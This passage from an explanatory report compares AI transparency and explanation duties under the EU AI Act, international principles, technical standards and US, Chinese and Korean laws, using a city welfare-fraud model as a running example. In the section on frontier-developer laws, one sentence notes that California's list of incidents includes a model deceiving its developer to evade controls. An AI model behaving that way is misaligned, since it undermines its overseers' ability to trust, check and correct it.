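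The law does not require a label on AI-written text if a competent person has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and readers can find out who is responsible for it. Correcting the spelling does not count as review. A newspaper can use this exception for an article, and the city could use it for a web page about new benefit rules, provided an official has checked the substance.

### The guidelines and the code of practice

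The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they would apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, provides the translations and describes the guidelines as adopted.

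A voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, gives more practical help with marking and labelling. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026) describes the code's advice to deployers on where to put labels, including a publicly available EU icon, and on spoken disclaimers for audio. The code does not cover the duties to identify a chatbot and to tell people about emotion recognition.

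The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the code as an adequate way to show compliance. If a company signs the code, authorities will focus on whether it follows the code and may reduce a fine if it does, but signing does not create a legal presumption of compliance. Companies that do not sign must justify their own methods, for example by comparing them with the code, and can expect more questions.

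The marking duty needs this kind of coordination more than the other duties do. A mark is of little use to readers who can't detect it, so the guidelines require providers to supply a detection tool with the mark and to make their detection methods work with one another's. Providers do not have to use techniques that are still experimental. Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with this duty. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two.

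### General-purpose models and the EU database

If the company built the city's chatbot on another firm's language model, it needs information from that firm. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. Providers must also keep more detailed technical documentation for authorities that request it, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Providers of most freely licensed open-source models must publish the summary but don't have to supply either set of documentation.

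The training summary resembles the one California requires, but its stated purpose is narrower. According to a recital, the summary should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to enforce their rights, while protecting trade secrets.

For high-risk systems, the main source of public information will be an EU database. Providers must register most Annex III systems before selling them, and must include a description of each system's purpose and operating logic and, outside policing and migration, its instructions for use. Public authorities must also register their use of a system, with a summary of the fundamental rights impact assessment that Article 27 requires before first use. A journalist could therefore find the fraud model's accuracy figures without asking the city or the company. Like Article 86, these registration duties lie outside the postponed sections but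 depend on the postponed classification, so they raise the same question of timing.

Systems that providers exempt from the high-risk rules also go into the database. The Omnibus kept this requirement, which its recitals call crucial for "public accountability", but removed the short summary of why the provider considered the system exempt. The provider still has to document its assessment and show it to authorities on request, but journalists and researchers have less information for finding systems that providers have wrongly exempted.

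The Omnibus also changed how equality bodies and other bodies that protect fundamental rights get documents under the AI Act. They now ask the market surveillance authority, which must obtain the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. The authority has enforcement powers, but these bodies now depend on how quickly it acts. They can still ask the provider or deployer directly where other laws give them that power.

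### What the flagged claimant would receive

In December 2026 the claimant can use the GDPR to get a copy of her data and have it corrected. If she can show that the decision was in effect fully automated, she can also demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the city applied to her. National administrative law may entitle her to reasons and an appeal. The AI Act gives her very little to rely on for now.

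Once the high-risk duties apply to the city's model, she should receive notice that it is in use and, if she asks, an explanation of its role and the main elements of the decision. This information would be much less useful to the council in judging the system as a whole. Applying Buijsman's five items to the fraud model shows what the city could still leave out.

| Buijsman's item | What the EU database should contain | What could stay undisclosed |
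|---|---|---|
| The values identified | The model's purpose, and a summary of the risks to fundamental rights | Whether the city also aims at contestability and voice |
| What each value means | Nothing specific | The city's definition of fairness |
| Measurable requirements | The company's measures of accuracy | The limit of 1.25 on the ratio between groups, and any target for objections |
| Performance over time | The model's accuracy and, where appropriate, wrong-flag rates of 2% and 6% | Rates of wrongful accusation of 1% and 5%, the 392 people accused, and their 98 objections |
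| Conflicts and choices | At most, a summary of the measures against the risks | Why the city chose its cut-off, and how many wrongful accusations it accepted |

The second item would stay undisclosed, and so would almost all of the third and fifth. The fourth would probably mislead the council most, because the company's figures, like a model card, leave out what caseworkers do. The city's impact assessment must describe human oversight and complaint arrangements, but it is done before the system is first used, so it cannot show how either worked in practice.

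The Omnibus removed one obstacle to better figures. Amsterdam could not test its holiday-rental model for ethnic bias because it had no data on ethnicity. A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers process such sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct bias that could lead to discrimination. They must show that other data would not be enough, limit who can see the sensitive data, and delete it afterwards. The article does not require deployers to run the test, and it does not give claimants or the council a right to see the result.

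## Transparency duties in other laws, principles and standards

Outside the European Union, the information the claimant could demand would depend on where she lived. Many governments have endorsed AI principles that no court can enforce. A few American states have passed binding laws, some to protect people subject to decisions and others to protect the public from disasters.

### Two sets of principles and a treaty

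The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. They include *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a longer recommendation on the ethics of AI. The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius.

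| | OECD principle | UNESCO recommendation | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values it names | Informed choice, the ability to challenge outcomes, trust | Human rights, a fair trial and effective remedy, democracy, trust | Human rights, democracy, the rule of law, accountability, autonomy |
| Place of explainability | Separate from transparency | A separate term, but serious decisions count as transparent only with an explanation | One aspect of transparency |
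| What an affected person should get | Plain information about an output, and enough information to challenge it | Notice, reasons, and a member of staff who can correct the decision | Where appropriate, enough information to contest the decision and sometimes the use of the system |
| Legal force | None | None | Binding on states that ratify it, once it is in force |

For the OECD, transparency means disclosing that AI is in use and enabling people to understand how a system works and was trained. Explainability means enabling people affected by an outcome to understand how the system reached it. Neither generally requires an organisation to publish source code or datasets, which may be trade secrets and too technical to help most people. The OECD warns that a duty to explain may make some systems less accurate and put small firms at a disadvantage.

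The 2024 revision changed who can expect an explanation. Under the 2019 text, people harmed by an outcome were supposed to get plain information about the factors and logic behind it, so that they could challenge it. Under the new text, organisations should give such information to everyone affected, but only "where feasible and useful". A separate clause, without that condition, says people harmed by an output should get the information they need to challenge it. A city that cannot explain its neural network could therefore more easily refuse a claimant who is only curious than one who objects to a decision. The difference may be small, though, because the OECD's commentary says objectors should receive the factors and logic only as far as is practicable.

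UNESCO's recommendation is more demanding. When a decision has lasting or serious effects on a person, they should get a meaningful explanation with it for the outcome to count as transparent. People should also be able to make their case to a designated employee who can review the decision. When there is a serious threat to human rights, transparency may also require sharing code or datasets.

The Council of Europe's convention would be binding. Its *Explanatory Report* (2024) treats explainability and interpretability as aspects of transparency, and calls accountability "inseparable" from transparency and oversight. Under Article 14, states must ensure that organisations document systems that could significantly affect human rights and give the information to authorised bodies. Where appropriate, affected people must get enough of that information to contest a decision that the system made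 or "substantially informed". Each state can decide what "substantially informed" means, so a city could again argue that its caseworkers made the decision.

Article 14 also goes beyond Article 86 of the EU's AI Act by requiring, where relevant, that the information be sufficient for people to contest the use of the system itself. This would let a claimant raise the councillor's question of whether the city should be using the model at all.

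She cannot rely on the convention yet. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even in force, it will not cover national defence, and states may exempt activities that protect national security. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, but each state can choose how to deal with other companies. The EU has declared that it will deal with them through the AI Act, so the convention may change little for companies there.

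The three texts use the same words for partly different demands, and other documents do the same. In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared seven documents, including the AI Act and the guidelines of the European Commission's expert group, and found that no two had a fully compatible idea of transparency. All seven called for information to suit its audience, but only four clearly named auditors as an audience and only two named regulators. The researchers often had to interpret vague passages, so the exact counts are debatable. This vagueness is also a problem for companies that have to comply, and technical standards are supposed to reduce it.

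### A standard with levels for each audience

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, drafted a standard meant to let assessors test a system's transparency. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft, which they helped write, in *IEEE P7001*. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that it was later ratified. The standard covers robots and software that make decisions with varying degrees of human involvement, including programs that recommend loans.

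The standard sets separate levels, from 0 to 5, for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Winfield and colleagues give these shortened versions for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual describing how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records what happened around the robot before and during an accident |
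| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, users' commands and the robot's actions |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A log that also records the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

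The city's fraud model shows how much one level can differ between users and investigators. At level 3 the caseworker, who is the user, could ask why the model had flagged a file and learn, for example, that a change of income and a house move had raised the score. An investigator at level 3 would get a time-stamped record of the facts entered for each claimant, the score, the flag and what the caseworker then did. These records could reveal how caseworkers treat groups A and B, but they would not include the reasons for the score until level 4.

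The claimant gets neither, because she does not operate the model. She belongs with the general public and bystanders, for whom level 1 requires only that a system identify itself as a machine. Higher levels add warnings and information about the data the system collects. The model could therefore reach a high level for users under the standard even if nobody told the claimant why it had flagged her. Her lawyer belongs to a different group and might get more, such as an assessment of the system's ethical risks.

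A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a seller could truthfully call the fraud model compliant because it came with a manual. Winfield and colleagues consider that claim misleading on its own and want assessors to report the level for every group. In their assessment, an invented robot teddy bear reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for the three expert groups. Readers can see from these results where the toy does badly, which they couldn't see from a single score.

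It is easier to test whether a system has a transparency feature than whether the feature helps people. The standard requires information to be honest and meaningful to its audience, but its drafters acknowledge that a working function for explaining why a system did something may still make people overconfident. They also found it hard to set requirements for a group when they could not foresee what it would use the information for. This difficulty supports the view that a transparency requirement has to specify its purpose.

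### A shared vocabulary for disclosure

ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), from two international standards organisations, takes a different approach. It lists and defines items of information that an organisation might disclose, and explains which are relevant to different people's aims. The items fall into four levels:

- Context covers effects on society and the environment, including labour practices.
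- System covers purposes, limits, uses to avoid, and how the organisation tests and governs the system.
- Model covers technical characteristics, the data used and how correct the outputs are.
- Dataset covers where the data came from, how people prepared them, and their biases.

Two of the system-level headings are "human factors" and "comparison with alternative systems". Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check would have been more informative if it had reported, under the second heading, how the model compared with the city's caseworkers in the pilot. But a taxonomy doesn't oblige an organisation to publish such results.

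CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) is the same text, adopted as a European standard. Its adoption does not by itself mean that a company following it complies with the AI Act. As a buyer, the city could still copy the relevant items into its contract for the fraud model, so that both sides would know what each term meant.

### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before the debate about AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, a lender must usually notify the applicant within 30 days and either state the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot just say that her score was too low.

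The lender has to name the facts that actually counted, even if the applicant cannot see their relevance. The official commentary gives the age of a car as an example. But the lender need not explain how or why a fact counted against her. The notice gives her something to check or change, but it omits the reason for the lender's rule, which Vredenburgh thinks people need in order to object to the rule.

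The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the main reasons. One accepted method compares the applicant with the average applicant, and another with applicants who barely passed. Suppose a lender scores applicants on two facts and approves anyone with at least 45 points.

| Fact | Her points | Average of all applicants | Average of those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 25 | 14 |
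| Existing debts | 20 | 26 | 31 |
| Total | 30 | 51 | 45 |

She is furthest behind on credit history, by 15 points, when compared with all applicants, but on debts, by 11 points, when compared with those who only just passed. A lender that considered only these two facts would probably mention both, but if it considered 30 and its notice listed four, the reasons she sees could depend on which comparison it chose. The city has the same freedom when it chooses a comparison for Shapley values, though lenders had it long before anyone used machine learning.

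In 2022 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that they could not excuse themselves by saying their models were too complex to explain. The duty is in the statute, which has no exception for complex models, so it would remain even if the agency withdrew its guidance. The rule has not stopped lenders from using statistical scores.

### Colorado's change of direction

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024, which was billed as the country's first "comprehensive AI law", according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Legislators replaced it before it took effect. Opponents feared overregulation, the Trump administration was trying to override state AI laws, and a bipartisan committee recommended a narrower version. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026.

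Colorado's old AI law concerned high-risk AI systems, while the new one covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado rewrites its AI law before it takes effect* (2026), these decisions include those about jobs, housing, loans, insurance, health care, education and essential government services.

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
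|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Impact assessments | Yes | No |
| Documents from developers to deployers | Yes | Yes |
| Notice to the person | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an unfavourable decision | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of data and human review | Yes | Yes |

DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Colorado has dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, and Goodwin reports that it has also dropped the impact assessments. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists the remaining duties of deployers, who must also keep records for three years.

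The new law mostly keeps the provisions that help individuals and drops those that would help someone judge the system. If a similar law applied to the welfare office, a claimant could learn that a model had influenced the decision, correct the record of a move she never made, and have a person review the decision. She might value that more than an impact assessment. But nobody would have to find out whether the city wrongly accused people in group B more often than those in group A.

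The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* notes that the state's attorney general must adopt rules clarifying the disclosures by the same date, so companies may have little time to prepare. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by xAI could delay the law.

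### Developers of the most capable models

By contrast, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to tell the public and the authorities how they manage severe risks. None of these laws gives anyone a right to an explanation of an AI system's output.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The law concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It would not cover a fraud model that led a city to accuse 392 honest people.

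New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state has opened registration for developers and that the law uses the same revenue threshold.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Published | A framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model | A safety framework |
| Sent to authorities | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risks from models the company uses internally | Reports of critical safety incidents |
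| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation |

A company that operates in both states will probably have to meet New York's shorter deadline for most incidents. That deadline gives authorities more time to act, but early reports are more likely to be incomplete or wrong, which is one reason to send them to an agency before the public sees them. California keeps individual incident reports out of public records and has its Office of Emergency Services publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027.

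Developers in California can also use graded disclosure by removing trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the full version for five years. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which gives authorities a source of information that management does not control.

These laws show why transparency can be valuable without explainability. An official assessing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon needs to know what the developer tested, what it found and what it would do if a test went badly. An explanation of why the model wrote a particular sentence would hardly help. A developer might still need explanations for its own investigations. California's list of incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, in a way that shows a greater risk of catastrophe.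 It could be hard to tell deception from an ordinary mistake without knowing how the model arrived at its answer.

A weakness of publishing safety frameworks is that developers write them, so a company can promise very little and easily keep its promises. Outsiders can see that the promises are weak but may not be able to check whether the company keeps them. Illinois's SB 315, which is similar to the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027, addresses the difficulty of checking. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Until then, people will have to rely largely on the companies' own accounts, on regulators and on whistleblowers.

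### Labels in China and South Korea

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, require visible or audible labels on much AI-generated content and hidden marks in the files. Unlike Article 50 of the AI Act, they also impose duties on the platforms that distribute this content. Platforms must check files for the marks, and label content as suspected AI output if they find no mark but detect other signs of AI generation. Labels on some content can make unlabelled fakes more credible, and these checks could reduce the number of fakes that go unlabelled. But a faulty detector would label genuine photographs as suspected AI output.

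South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI and must label its output, with a clear notice on realistic fakes. For high-impact systems, such as those used in lending or hiring, companies must also explain results and the main criteria behind them as far as is technically possible.

### What developers disclose in practice

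The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products. Researchers score each company's flagship model on 100 indicators, worth one point each, that cover how the company built the model, what the model can do and how people use it. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025), came out in December 2025 and reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happens after release.

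Scores varied widely among the 13 companies. Stanford University (2025) describes three groups, with scores of around 75, 35 and 15. IBM came first with 95, according to AIgazine's *IBM Hits 95 on AI Transparency Index While Industry Average Drops*. Since IBM satisfied 95 indicators, a company can disclose this much despite commercial secrecy, though one with a more valuable model may have more to lose.

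The 18-point fall is not a like-for-like comparison, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31. The new indicators might explain part of that drop, but the addition of new companies cannot. The Index itself also contributed to the 2024 average, because companies taking part that year released information they had not previously made public on an average of 16.6 indicators. Being scored may therefore have encouraged disclosure, at least for a while.

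A company's type of customer also seems to affect how transparent it is. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows that the four companies selling mainly to other businesses scored far higher than the rest. They earned about five times as many points on average on indicators about how they built their models. Business customers may be able to insist on information before they sign a contract, which members of the public cannot do. But there are only four such companies, so IBM's high score has a large effect on the comparison.

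These scores mostly reflect voluntary disclosure, because SB 53 was not yet in force and the European Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on model providers. Later editions may show whether legal duties change the scores. The Index counts what companies disclose rather than what readers can do with it, so a higher score would not necessarily mean better safety or more useful information.

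*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 250 users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 people who work on AI policy. The three groups largely agreed that transparency should help ensure accuracy and privacy. But only 28% of users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers.

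The researchers also asked respondents how important 13 features were, such as source citations, independent audits and ways to seek redress, and whether their AI tool offered them. The gap between importance and availability was much larger for users than for builders. Most users and builders came from an online survey platform, and most policymakers through personal contacts, so the percentages may not hold for these groups in general. Some users may also have said a feature was missing because they had not found it. Companies could fix that by putting the information where people use the tool, without disclosing anything new.
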